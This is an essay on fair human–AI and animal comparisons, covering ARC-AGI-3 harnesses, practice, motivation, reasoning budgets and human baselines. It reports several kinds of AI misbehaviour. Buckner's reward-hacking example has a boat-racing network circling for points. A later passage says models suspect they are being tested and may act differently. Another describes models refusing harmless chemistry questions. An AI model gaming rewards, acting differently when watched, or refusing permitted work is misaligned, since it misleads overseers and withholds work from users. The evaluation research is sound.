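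### Removing an obstacle or supplying the answer

The ARC Prize Foundation's launch rules excluded purpose-built harnesses from the official results. It had good reason to be wary of them, because a harness can contain some or all of the answer. To show how little a high score can mean, the foundation released one that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. Other harnesses contain part of the answer, such as advice to look for a player-controlled object or a program for searching mazes, so their scores partly measure the designer's intelligence.

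The foundation also ran an experiment, hiring researchers to build general harnesses using three public games and then trying the harnesses on the others. A harness from Duke University let Opus 4.6 search its past observations with code, and raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that neither perception nor the input format was limiting the models.

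The results support the first conclusion better than the second. One success shows that the format doesn't make a game impossible. But a harness that lets a model process grids with code may have succeeded because it made the grids easier to read.

OpenAI's two settings are a different case because they contain no advice about puzzles and OpenAI offers them to all its developers. In a reply reported by The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. Different companies' settings might create a "parity issue", which he considered acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

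ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

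Those headline figures come from different reasoning settings, "max" and "high". With both harnesses on "high", the gap was larger, at 54.8% versus 99.9%. The adapter run also cost less than half as much. Even with reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to "low", which also suggests that lost memory was the problem. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

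Later models show gaps of a similar size. The December scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness, but its scores for the other models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
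| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Which model scores higher depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter. Comparing scores from different harnesses is even more misleading. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

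The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people than the Standard harness does. The human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so having to rebuild a plan from notes is an auxiliary demand that only the models faced. ARC Prize replies that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to cope with the Standard harness. That may well be right, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but the people in San Francisco didn't have to demonstrate it.

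With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, but the conditions still weren't equal. Astra had unlimited time to think before each move and could keep a more exact record than most people could. The human players had a time limit and earned money for finishing games, however many moves they took. The result therefore doesn't show how many actions people would need if they had a notebook, more time and a reason to use fewer.

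### Harnesses that write code

Harnesses that let a model write and run programs are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, which favoured high scores, while the human players had only one attempt.

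ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a code interpreter. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, since the human players had neither an interpreter nor a scratch pad. Including the tools is no drawback for a claim about what an AI system can do, because people who use these systems for work usually let them run code.

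There is now less reason than at launch to worry that a purpose-built harness works only on games its designers have seen. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which used hidden games, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs while they played. Both systems coped with unfamiliar games, but all the games shared a format that the systems had been designed for. The scores also don't measure how much the harness added, which would require running the same model without it.

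### Varying the harness while the task stays fixed

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) follows a design that other researchers could copy. It runs four versions of an agent on the same 25 games, with the same two models at the same two levels of reasoning effort. A comparison with people needs a few more steps:

1. Fix the games, the model version, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the action limit and the scoring before the first run.
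2. Write down what the human players had. For ARC-AGI-3, this was a picture, the available actions, their own memory and no code.
3. Run the model with a minimal harness, then add one feature at a time, such as retained reasoning, summaries of old moves, a code interpreter or advice about the task.
4. Develop any purpose-built part on public games, stop changing it, and test it on hidden ones. A gain that appears only on the public games probably came from the designers' knowledge of them.
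5. Put a much weaker model, or a program that picks moves at random, into the same harness. If the score stays high, the harness is doing most of the work.
6. Repeat every condition equally often and report all the runs. ARC Prize uses a single run, so a difference such as 99.9% against 98.4% may be chance.
7. Change the human conditions too. Some people could play with a notebook. Others could play as a relay, in which each person makes one move and leaves notes for the next, which is close to what the Standard harness demands of a model.

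The report should then give both results side by side, with levels completed and actions used listed separately where possible. For GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, it might begin like this:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | High | High |
| What carries over between moves | Notes the model chose to write | Private reasoning, with summaries of older text |
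| Score | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Closest human condition | A relay of players passing on notes (not tested) | One person playing the whole game (tested) |
| Claim it best supports | How models from different companies compare through one minimal interface | How efficiently the model learns a new game when, like a person, it can remember its own thinking |

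## Equalising instructions, practice and motivation

People in psychology experiments usually get an explanation, a few practice problems and some payment. An ape may get months of training and pieces of fruit, while a language model often gets a single prompt. Any of these differences can raise or lower a score without a difference in competence, even when the participants being compared can all perceive the problem and express an answer.

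### Instructions and worked examples

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on hard grammar problems in which nested clauses separate a verb from the subject it must agree with. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen (2023) then gave models a prompt with a few examples, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Those models are now several generations old, but a researcher could easily make the same mistake with a new one.

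Examples can show a subject what the tester wants, or they can teach the skill itself. A few sentences are unlikely to teach a model how English verbs agree across nested clauses, so in this case they probably helped it apply grammar it already had. If a test uses an invented rule, however, five examples may teach all of it, and people should then see the same five. The examples also need to be balanced. If they all end in a plural verb, a model can get half the test right by always choosing the plural.

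The simplest precaution is to give the human participants and the model the same written instructions. These should state what counts as a correct answer, whether wrong guesses are penalised and whether speed matters. People can ask the experimenter questions, so the experimenter should add any answers to the model's prompt. Both can restate the task in their own words before the test, which reveals some misunderstandings that would otherwise affect scores.

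### Practice and the chimpanzee who beat the students

Animals can't read instructions, so they learn a task by practising it. When researchers give the same task to people, the animals may have had much more practice. In the best-known case, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students on a memory test.

Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, first taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the later memory test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places after the subject touched a white circle. White squares covered the numerals after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest exposure leaves too little time to look around the screen. Someone who touches the five squares at random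 gets the order right once in 120 tries on average.

The students did well until the exposure became very short. The figures for Ayumu at 210 milliseconds come from Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, and those for the students from Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*:

| Numerals visible for | Ayumu, correct trials | Nine students, correct trials |
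|---|---|---|
| 650 milliseconds | about the same as the students | about 80% |
| 210 milliseconds | about 79% | about 40% |

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, and described the conditions as "exactly identical". The screen and the procedure were the same, but the amount of practice was not. The chimpanzee Ayumu had ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student in the human group had one. Before the test, Ayumu had also practised in four sessions a day, five or six days a week, according to an article on cogsci.nl that cites the study's supplementary data. If those sessions also had 50 trials each, Ayumu did at least 1,000 practice trials a week.

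Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu's accuracy hardly depended on the exposure time even in the first session. The ten test sessions therefore probably didn't produce his lead, but the earlier training, which had begun at least a year before, could have.

Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice on the task, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson published a similar experiment in 2010. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, report that people who followed Ayumu's training protocol in that experiment were correct 90% of the time, significantly more often than Ayumu. For five numerals at 210 milliseconds, the results look like this:

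| | Little or no practice | Extensive practice |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 40% | About the same as Ayumu in one experiment, 90% in another |
| Ayumu | Not possible, because a chimpanzee first has to learn the numerals | about 79% |

The original study compared unpractised people with a practised chimpanzee, Ayumu. The amount of practice could not be equalised, because the students had used numerals since childhood. The closest substitute is to let both sides practise until they stop improving, and then compare their performance. With five numerals, that comparison no longer provides evidence that Ayumu's memory is better than a person's. A few successful people are enough to refute the claim that people cannot do a task, but two are too few to estimate how well practised people do on average.

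The evidence from harder versions is less clear. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online as a free game, which about 170 people played. Among those who did well on five numerals overall, 66 came within five percentage points of Ayumu's accuracy at the shortest exposure. Roberts and Quillinan selected this group for its high scores, so it doesn't represent ordinary people. The game was also easier than the original because the five numerals were always 1 to 5, without gaps. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts (3%), and the best player succeeded in 18%. Ayumu reportedly succeeds in about 80% of attempts with eight numerals.

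Most players had very little practice, with a median of 24 trials. Every extra 1,000 trials was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals touched correctly, though some of that may be because people who were good at the game kept playing. Ayumu may well have a real advantage with eight or nine numerals, but testing this would require people with months of practice.

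Read and colleagues also doubt that the task measures working memory. The white squares may not have erased the after-image that a bright numeral leaves in the eye, and the experiment controlled how long the numerals were visible but not how long the subject had to remember them. If they are right, equal practice would give a fair comparison of scores but not of working memory.

A task that needs little training avoids much of the problem. In a later experiment, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best animals kept track of at least four boxes, and that one young chimpanzee kept track of more than seven. Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, said the chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children, according to SEED Lab's *New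 study on chimpanzee working memory*.

### What counts as practice for a model

A language model's weights normally stay the same during a test, so it doesn't improve from one question to the next unless it can use information from earlier questions. Researchers can give it practice by putting solved problems in the prompt or by letting it keep notes. They can also train it further on similar problems, but this changes the weights, so any later result is for a new version of the model. Its original training is also a form of practice, and may have included the test items.

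Researchers cannot give a person and a model the same prior experience, but they can give both a task with newly invented rules and record their scores before practice and after 5, 20 and 100 problems with feedback. The early scores and the rate of improvement are evidence of how quickly each side learns, and the level at which the scores stop rising is evidence of what it can learn to do. Researchers cannot separate the two using a single score from an unpractised group.

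### Rewards that differ in value

Even a subject that understands a task and has practised it may not try very hard. Research on patience shows how much the choice of reward can matter. In surveys, people say they would wait weeks or months for more money, whereas most animals in experiments wait less than a minute for more food. These results suggested that patience was uniquely human.

Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, compared the two kinds of evidence more carefully. They used a standard formula for how a reward loses value with delay:

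present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means less patience. People's answers to a questionnaire about imaginary sums gave an average k of 0.0116 per day. At that rate, $60 in 172 days is worth as much as $20 now. In a separate experiment, chimpanzees were equally likely to choose two grape halves immediately or six after about two minutes. Both cases involve waiting for three times as much, so a careless comparison would make people seem more than 100,000 times as patient as chimpanzees.

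But the people had only imagined waiting, and for money. Rosati and colleagues therefore gave 19 chimpanzees and 40 people real choices between two pieces of food and six. The people picked a snack they liked, such as peanuts or popcorn, and the experimenters had asked them not to eat for an hour beforehand. Another 20 people chose between 20 cents at once and 60 cents after two minutes. The table gives the share of choices for the larger reward, using only the chimpanzees' first test session:

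| | Chimpanzees, food | People, food | People, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards available at once | 88.9% | 77.5% | not tested |
| Larger reward after two minutes | 71.7% | 19.2% | 56.7% |

People usually chose the larger portion when it came at once, so they wanted more food. They also waited the same two minutes much more often for 40 extra cents, so the wait itself was bearable. Eight of the 20 people offered money waited every time, while nobody offered food did. Rosati and Hare (2016) list several other studies in which people discounted delayed food or juice more steeply than small amounts of money.

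Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees and people may have differed in how much they wanted the food and how much they lost by waiting. Two minutes may be worth more to a student than four peanuts. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that only people can wait minutes for a reward, but poor evidence that chimpanzees are generally more patient than people, because changing the reward tripled the rate at which people waited.

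Researchers can check for low motivation by repeating a very easy problem at the end of a session, as in the marmoset study that found a late drop in scores. They can also make careless answers less rewarding by offering more options. A monkey that guesses finds the food half the time with two cups, but only 11% of the time with nine. A low chance of guessing correctly is one of the features that Schubiger and colleagues list as improving monkeys' performance on memory tests. Washburn and Gulledge (1995), in *Game-like tasks for comparative research*, recommended computer games to bridge differences between groups, and used one to compare people's and monkeys' memory for sequences of colours.

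### Animals and people who drop out

Researchers often deal with unmotivated subjects by leaving them out. This is harmless if those subjects differ only in motivation. If some of them gave up because the task was too hard, the remaining group will look more capable than the population it came from.

Schubiger, Kissling and Burkart (2019) tested this in *Does opportunistic testing bias cognitive performance in primates?* with 27 marmosets and eight squirrel monkeys. They gave the animals far longer than usual, up to five months for some tasks, and compared those that finished within the normal time with those that needed more. Not every animal took every test, but the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the six tasks.

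The result is reassuring, but the groups were small. In one memory task, nine animals finished on time and five late, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also could not test animals that never finished. Of 15 marmosets that began a task in which the rewarded object changed partway through, seven completed it, six stopped taking part, and two got stuck choosing the same side. The researchers accept that such animals may differ in ability.

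Exclusions bias a comparison most when they affect one side more than the other. In another memory task, the normal time limit would have removed four of the eight marmosets that eventually finished, but only one of the seven squirrel monkeys. If the slow animals had also performed worse on the task, excluding them would have raised the marmosets' average more than the squirrel monkeys'.

Human participants rarely refuse to continue, but some rush, especially when they are paid for each completed task. Suppose 100 people take a test with four options per question. Eighty try hard and get 80% right, while 20 click at random and get 25%. The average is 69%, so a model that scores 75% is above the group average but below the average of those who tried. Very short response times and wrong answers to trivially easy questions can reveal who rushed. Roberts and Quillinan, who could not watch their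 online players, checked completion times for signs of cheating and found none, but their players were unpaid and had little reason to cheat.

Some participants now let an AI answer for them, so the human baseline partly measures AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a text-summarising task. In a later study by the same group, asking workers not to do this and making it harder, such as by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. Chatbots have since become much more capable and widely used, so these measures may no longer be enough. Testing people in person is safer when the baseline matters.

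Researchers should set any exclusion rule before they see the scores and report the results with and without the excluded people. The rule should not depend on the answers to the main test, because it may then remove people who tried and failed, and unfairly raise the human baseline. Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, notes that researchers can also adjust for motivation statistically after an experiment if they have some measure of it.

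### Reasoning budget as a kind of effort

A model's score can depend on how much work it does, whether or not it has any motivation. The closest counterpart to effort is the reasoning budget. Millière and Rathkopf compare a small budget to making a student solve a maths problem without pen and paper. The student may fail and then succeed once they can write, so the first failure is poor evidence that they don't know the method.

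Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which the extra work involves no writing. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal calculations as often as the researcher chooses before it produces a word. The test sentence described someone making small lamps by putting glow sticks into jars, who needed bigger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. With the same sentence and the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

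Most models reason in text, and software can control the length of that text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple method for s1-32B, a small model trained to reason. If the model exceeds its limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. If the researcher wants more reasoning, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait". Commercial models usually offer named settings instead, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

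These settings can change results as much as switching to a different model. *GIM* (2026), a study of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, treated each model at each setting as a separate test-taker and estimated its ability on a common scale. In the simplest version of such a scale, the chance of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Claude 4.6 Opus gained the most from "low" to "high", rising by 0.92. A gain of that size would raise its chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to about 72%. Several other models gained between 0.6 and 0.9, which is comparable to the difference between two leading models. The setting can therefore affect how models rank, or whether one is judged to be just above or just below people. The gains also varied by subject. From "low" to "medium", the average gain was 0.42 for spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 for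 problems about satisfying constraints.

More reasoning doesn't always help. *FutureSim* (2026) had GPT-5.5 forecast world events at five levels of effort. Accuracy was significantly higher at the "high" level than at lower levels, but did not improve further at the level above it. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two small open models attempted competition mathematics problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They got 28.2% and 24.8% right at 500 tokens, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens before falling.

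The useful amount of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that extra computation soon stopped helping on easier mathematics tests but kept helping for longer on harder mathematics and science tests. A reasoning budget chosen on easy problems may therefore be too small for hard ones, and the resulting drop in performance could look like a limit on the model's ability.

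*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds two warnings from research on agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Effort settings with the same name can work through different mechanisms, so "high" for one model isn't necessarily equal to "high" for another. The paper also cites a leaderboard on which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Researchers should therefore test several settings and report the name, tokens, time and cost of each.

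### Answering habits, refusals and suspicion

A prompt can also change how much work a model does. Asking older models to "think step by step" substantially improved their results because it made them write out intermediate steps. Models that reason by default need this less, but a request for a brief answer may still make them skip useful steps. If a model gets advice about how to approach a problem, people should get it too, unless the claim is about how the model performs with that advice.

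Training can leave a model with answering habits that look like low effort or a lack of ability. The models in Dentella's grammar study said "yes" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the sentence. Researchers can help separate this habit from grammatical ability by reversing the question in half the trials, so that "yes" is the right answer for an ungrammatical sentence.

Refusals raise the same problem as animals that drop out of a study. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 chemistry questions because they resemble dangerous ones, and gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its score is 72% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are excluded. The second figure is a better estimate of what the model knows, but only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. For a user, a refusal may be as unhelpful as a mistake. A report should give both figures and treat people's blank answers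 the same way.

Recent models also often say they suspect they are being tested. They may then behave differently in a test than elsewhere, which makes any result harder to interpret.

### Equal conditions or each side's best

Researchers have to decide whether to give both sides the same conditions or the conditions in which each does best. The choice depends on the claim:

| Claim | Practice | Effort and reward |
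|---|---|---|
| One side learns a new task faster | The same new problems and feedback, with every attempt recorded | A reason for people to try from the start; a fixed, adequate reasoning budget |
| One side can reach a higher level | As much as each side needs to stop improving | Whatever produces each side's best results |
| One side would do a particular job better | What workers and the system would get in that job | Normal pay and time; a reasoning budget that an employer would pay for |

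In practice, it is often worth running both kinds of comparison:

1. Write down the claim and decide which kinds of help would do part of the work being tested. A hint that gives away the rule is not a fair way to improve either side's conditions.
2. Start with the same instructions, examples and feedback for both sides. Where an equal amount means little, as with time and tokens, record what each side used.
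3. Use separate practice problems to look for each side's best conditions. For people, vary the practice, time and payment. For the model, vary the prompt, the examples and the reasoning budget.
4. Apply the same stopping rule to both. For example, stop adding practice or reasoning when two successive increases each improve the score by less than one percentage point.
5. Fix the conditions and the exclusion rules, then test both sides on new problems.
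6. Report the scores under equal and best conditions together, with the amount of practice, time and money that each required.

If the same side leads in both comparisons, unequal help is unlikely to explain its lead. If the order changes, the researcher should add the kinds of help one at a time to find out which one changed it. A model that overtakes people only with a very large reasoning budget may support a claim about what it can do, but not a claim that it does better with the same resources. If people overtake the model only after a week of practice, the first result was accurate for beginners but should not be applied to people in general.

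## Choosing the people and resources the AI is compared with

"Human level" has no definite meaning until someone names the people, the conditions they worked under and the way their answers became a score. Suppose an AI answers 70% of a test's questions correctly, and researchers collect these invented results from people:

| People and scoring | Human score | The AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-olds, average | 41% | above human level |
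| Adults, average, with 30 minutes | 62% | above |
| Adults, average, with two hours and a search engine | 73% | below |
| Specialists, average, with 30 minutes | 78% | below |
| Twenty adults, most common answer to each question | 76% | below |
| Twenty adults, best individual | 81% | below |
| Twenty adults, questions that at least one of them got right | 96% | below |

All seven figures could come from careful research, and each suits a different claim. A children's average helps answer questions about which abilities develop early, but matching it is poor evidence that a system could do an adult's job. Specialists who do the job are a better comparison for that claim.

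The best individual's score depends on how many people took the test. If adults average 62% with a standard deviation of 10 points and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 people will get about 81% and the best of 1,000 about 94%. So "better than the best human" means little unless the size of the group is given. The top scorer has usually been lucky as well as able, and would tend to score lower on a second set of questions.

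The 96% pooled score counts a question as correct if any member of the group answers it correctly. The group can produce its most common answer, but it may not be able to reach 96% together, because its members may not know who is right. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games rests on the same kind of pooled score.

The choice of human baseline has affected whether a model counts as above human level. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 very hard questions, with internet access. The average team solved about 19% of the questions, and the teams together solved about 35%, counting every question that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, scored 22%, so it was above or below human level depending on whether the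 teams' results were averaged or pooled. Newer models have since overtaken both o4-mini and the teams. According to Digital Applied (2026), an audit by Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, and Claude Fable 5 reached about 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected version.

For general claims, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing the AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This is a sensible default, but such samples are expensive and rare. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that the dense data needed for good measurement often exist only for unrepresentative groups. Boesch made the same complaint about studies of apes and children.

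### Comparing machines with idealised people

Some comparisons measure AI against an idea of how people think instead of against actual people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining an ability by the way humans show it while also exaggerating how well humans do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) looked for this bias in four criticisms of deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind most modern AI. Critics said that the networks need too much data, that altered images fool them, that nobody can tell why they decide as they do, and that they exploit loopholes in their goals (reward hacking). Buckner argues that people would fare about as badly if held to the same standards.

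The argument works best for the complaint about unexplained decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of several options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them a different one. Most people readily justify choosing the option they had rejected, often without noticing the switch. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated do something similar. If only the right hemisphere sees an instruction to walk, the patient gets up and may explain that they wanted a Coke. These cases show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone knows the real cause of their behavior, though the situations are too unusual to show that people are usually wrong about their own reasons. Critics who contrast opaque machines with transparent humans are therefore comparing the machines with an idealized human.

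Reward hacking is harder to judge. A network trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares this to a trick in Fallout 4, where players spent up to 12 hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. People do chase scores at the expense of the original purpose, but the statue builders could presumably say what the game was for and play it properly if asked. The boat network had no goal besides the score, so its circling doesn't show whether it could have pursued another one. A fair test would give both the players and the network the intended goal and check whether they still took the shortcut.

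The difference in training data is harder to dismiss. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people usually undercount the examples humans learn from. At ten to twelve images a second, an infant gets at least 6,000 views of a new toy in ten minutes, and its brain may replay them many times during sleep, so Buckner would count this as tens of thousands of examples. But consecutive views are nearly identical, and nobody knows how much the brain learns from replaying them. Each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000 to close the gap with AlphaGo.

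One experiment suggests that learning from a single example is a real human ability. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, showed people five groups of computer-generated objects, with five examples of each, and then a single example from a new group. The people and a simple neural-network classifier had to say which group further objects belonged to:

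| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, familiar group | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy trials, new group | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard trials, familiar group | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard trials, new group | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The 134 people did about as well with one example as with five. They could not have seen the objects before, since these were meaningless shapes. But they had spent their lives looking at other objects, which is the kind of practice outside the laboratory that Buckner describes. The network had also been trained beforehand, on photographs. Cowley and colleagues attribute the collapse in its performance to the way it handled groups of unequal size, so the result is evidence against that classifier and much weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

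Buckner's answer on altered images is the weakest of the four. It relies partly on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can predict a network's strange labels, but most of that agreement disappeared when people had 48 labels to choose from. It also relies on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on altered images and found that the networks still classified ordinary photographs well. The networks must have been using features that help to tell objects apart but that people don't notice. This is a good defence of the networks' competence, but it doesn't support the claim that networks see as people do, because people apparently don't use those features.

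The best reply to Buckner is that a shared failing can hide a large difference in degree. Two drivers who both have accidents are not equally safe if one has them a hundred times as often. Showing that a criticism is unfair therefore requires measuring how often each side fails under similar conditions, not just finding some people who fail in the same way. Buckner concedes part of this, saying that the aim is only to show that these criticisms don't establish a fundamental difference between networks and people, not to establish a deep similarity.

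Some standards don't depend on what people can do. If someone claims that a program always draws valid conclusions, one invalid conclusion refutes the claim, however many people would have made the same mistake. An idealised standard like this becomes unfair when critics apply it only to the machine and then report the shortfall as a gap between machine and human. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of comparing an AI with tired or careless people and calling it superhuman.

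### How researchers measure people, and how often they say so

Researchers can avoid both errors by testing real people and describing them. Many AI papers do neither. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, found that 146 papers had a human baseline and 305 did not. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about pictures. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it. Only one report stated how long people had to answer, and only one other gave the screen resolution.

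Details about the people tested can matter more than their score. Cowley and colleagues found that several well-known language tests on which models had "outperformed humans" gave no information on how many people took part, how researchers had recruited them or how much their results varied. They also mention a claim of superhuman image recognition that rested on one person. In 2015, a Microsoft network made errors on 4.9% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 5.1% for a researcher who had practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. With that many pictures, chance alone could move the researcher's figure by about a percentage point either way. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong.

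Cowley and colleagues recommend designing the test around known differences between people and programs, giving both sides the same trials or at least trials of matched difficulty, and following the ordinary practices of experimental psychology. In their own study, they used invented objects so that people could not draw on experience, and labelled the groups with letters so that the names gave no clues. They also showed people blurred reminders of the examples, to test learning rather than memory. The practices from psychology include running a small pilot study, randomizing the order of trials, asking questions that check attention, and reporting how much people varied. Members of the research team should not serve as participants, because they know too much about the task.

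In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues published a larger review, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They checked 115 human baselines against a list covering design, recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation, and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Their recommendations overlap with those of Cowley and colleagues, but put more weight on defining the population the participants are supposed to represent, recruiting enough participants, and reporting the uncertainty in both the human and AI scores.

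Not every evaluation needs a human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers who have a baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without one have to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and provide another reference point. This is better than using a few conveniently available colleagues as a baseline.

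### Equal scores from different mistakes

Even a well-measured baseline is usually reported as one number, and two test-takers with the same score may have got different questions wrong. This matters little for claims about scores, but the pattern of errors is better evidence than the total for whether an AI solves problems the way people do.

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure of this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two subjects agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Some agreement will occur by chance, and the measure, called error consistency, removes it:

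error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their accuracy is identical in all three of these cases:

| Questions both got wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Geirhos and colleagues found that the image-recognition networks of 2020 agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, while people agreed with one another much more. A study a year later found that networks trained on far more pictures often came closer to the human pattern, though a substantial gap remained. Measuring agreement between people is essential because they don't all make the same mistakes, and a model can't be expected to match them better than they match each other. The measure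 of agreement becomes unreliable when either the people or the model make very few errors.

Many psychological experiments have no right answers, so researchers have to compare models' answers directly with people's. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) did this on a large scale, with 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments test commonsense reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for a bad outcome or whether a pile of blocks will stay up. A single specification of each experiment generates both a web page for people and a prompt for models, which keeps the instructions, pictures and answer options closely matched. Each of fifty language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, answered every question ten times.

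The main score, R², is the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly from question to question, and 0 if they are unrelated. To find out how high a score could reasonably go, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves with each other, with a correction for their smaller size:

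| Experiments with | Best model | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models generally matched people better, but over two years the match improved much more slowly than scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning.

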